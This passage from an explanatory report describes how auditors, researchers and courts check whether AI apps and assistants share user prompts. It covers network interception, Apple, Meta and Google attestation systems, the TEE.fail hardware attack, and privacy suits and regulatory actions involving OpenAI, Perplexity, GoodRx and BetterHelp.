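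An app that works offline could still send prompts to the vendor once it reconnects. It might save each prompt in a file and upload the file later, perhaps overnight with an error report. It might also use the local model only when it has no connection and send prompts to a server at all other times. The offline test would give the same result in each case.

The auditor should therefore repeat the question with the network on. After the offline test, the auditor should also reconnect the device through an interception proxy and record its traffic for several days. If the auditor can decrypt the traffic, searching it for the seeded prompt can reveal a delayed upload. If not, the total size of the uploads still limits how much the app could have sent. Searching the app's stored files for the prompt can reveal a queued upload before the app sends it. Even then, an update the following week could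 change how the app behaves.

### Checking the software on the server

Large models often need more computing power than a phone has. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024, runs some requests from its devices on Apple's servers and gives outsiders a way to check what those servers do. It relies on remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a statement about the software it is running. As Apple describes the design, a request goes through these steps:

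1. Apple computes a measurement, a hash that identifies one exact version of the server software, and enters it in a public log. Anyone who keeps a copy of the log can detect a later change, because new entries can only follow the old ones.
2. Apple publishes the matching software image within 90 days so that researchers can inspect it. They can also run it on a Mac in a test environment that Apple supplies.
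3. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed statement also covers a public key for sending that server encrypted data.
4. The user's phone obtains statements from several servers. It checks that each signature comes from genuine Apple hardware and that each measurement appears in the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. A server running unlisted software cannot decrypt the request.
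6. Another company's relay passes the request on, so Apple's servers do not see the user's IP address. The server answers and, according to Apple, keeps nothing.

A census of the phone's traffic would record only encrypted data going to the relay. Attestation adds evidence about what happens after the data leaves the phone, because researchers can examine the software that handled the request and look for code that stores prompts or sends them elsewhere. If Wren used such a system, its sales to the broker would require code that outsiders could find.

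That evidence still depends on Apple, which makes the chips, certifies their keys and writes the phone software that accepts or rejects a server. Apple has published source code for only some components, so researchers must study much of the rest as compiled programs. They can also miss mistakes, and because of the 90-day allowance, they may find a problem only after people have used the server. The guarantee covers only requests that go to these servers. If Siri passes a question to ChatGPT with the user's permission, OpenAI receives it under its own terms.

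Meta and Google have built similar systems. Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, and the app is designed to check the server's measurement against a log kept by an outside company. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which uses Google's own AI chips. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's system at Google's request and found that, under some conditions, someone could use timing to link users to their requests despite the relay that hides their addresses. Google considered the risk low. NCC Group also concluded that the design protects data well against outsiders and individual insiders, but not against Google acting as a whole.

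An attacker can also compromise the hardware itself. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment placed between a server's processor and its memory, they extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors, including keys for signing attestations. Someone with one of these signing keys can sign a false statement about what a server is running. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is hard for a stranger to get but which the company that owns the data centre already has. Google's and Meta's designs use server processors of this general type, while Apple's uses its own chips, which the researchers did not attack.

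### What courts and regulators can obtain

Investigators with legal powers can demand contracts, server logs and staff emails. Tests of recorded traffic have sometimes come before such investigations. In February 2020 Consumer Reports published tests in which GoodRx, a service offering discounts on prescription medicines, sent other companies the names of medicines people had looked up. Three years later, the FTC's complaint alleged that in August 2019 GoodRx had also compiled lists of people who bought particular medicines, such as those for heart disease, and uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook to show them health-related ads. The users' devices took no part in that upload, so a census could not have recorded it. GoodRx settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to a $1.5 million penalty.

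The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, a counselling service, uploaded the email addresses of more than 7 million people, and that Facebook matched over 4 million of them to its users. The number of matches had to come from the companies. The FTC made its order final in July 2023, and BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for refunds.

Private plaintiffs in the United States usually get access to a company's internal records only after their case survives a motion to dismiss, so they need specific evidence at the start. In October 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over Meta's tracking code on the state motor vehicle department's website. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*, the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received any personal or embarrassing information. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that another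 judge dismissed a suit about Google's Gemini that July because it gave too few details of what data Google accessed. Those plaintiffs may file an amended complaint. A recorded request containing the plaintiff's own words would help supply the evidence both suits lacked, but a list of the trackers on a page would not.

Bekos and colleagues cite two proposed class actions against OpenAI and one against Perplexity, all alleging that embedded trackers sent details of conversations to other companies. In one, Amargo Couture, a Californian user, accuses OpenAI of disclosing ChatGPT queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss that Couture consented by accepting the privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). If the judge agrees, the case could end without anyone establishing what Meta and Google did with the data. In the Perplexity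 case, too, a recording of network traffic could show what the trackers received but not how their owners used it.

In a newer case about Perplexity's own data collection, two users of the Comet browser, Sean Libiran and Megan Martin, allege that the browser sent Perplexity the full address of every page they opened, with identifiers for the device and visitor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026), the complaint names the exact web address receiving these requests, a level of detail that the dismissed suits apparently lacked. The plaintiffs say the requests stop in a tab once the user starts a conversation with the assistant there, so an auditor who always began by typing a prompt could miss them.

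They also say that switching off a privacy setting made no difference. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) calls this the Browsing History Access Setting, while *Perplexity Sued Over Comet Browser 'Sending Browsing History' After Users Opted Out* (Faisal, 2026) describes a switch labelled "Comet Assistant". Anyone repeating the test should record which switches they changed. Faisal reports that, according to the filing, the addresses were apparently sent to prepare suggested prompts for the assistant's side panel. Only Perplexity's records could show whether it also kept the addresses or used them for something else.

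Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a third suit, in which two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of letting people at outside companies review conversations without consent. No recording from a device could reveal this kind of review.

| Case | What recorded traffic can show | What requires internal records | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couture's suit against OpenAI | Whether ChatGPT's page sent queries or identifiers to Meta and Google | What OpenAI knew, and what the recipients kept or used | OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss it in July 2026 |
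| Suit over outside reviewers of ChatGPT chats | Nothing about the reviewers | Who read which conversations, and under what contract | The users filed it in September 2026 |
| Libiran and Martin's suit against Perplexity | Which page addresses and identifiers Comet sent | How long Perplexity kept them, and why | They filed it on 27 November 2026, and Perplexity had not responded two days later |

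The IMDEA researchers' findings have reached regulators in Europe. In its statement on LeakyLM, IMDEA Networks said that the vendors lacked a clear legal basis for sharing the data and told users too little about it, both of which are problems under the GDPR. Rijo reports that Spain's data protection authority had asked for a review at EU level by October 2026. The request is not a finding that any vendor broke the law. The GDPR generally gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its main EU office, so the Spanish authority may not be able to decide such cases alone. The lead authority can order a vendor to hand over information and can inspect its premises and equipment, which would let it compare the requests the researchers recorded with the vendor's own logs.
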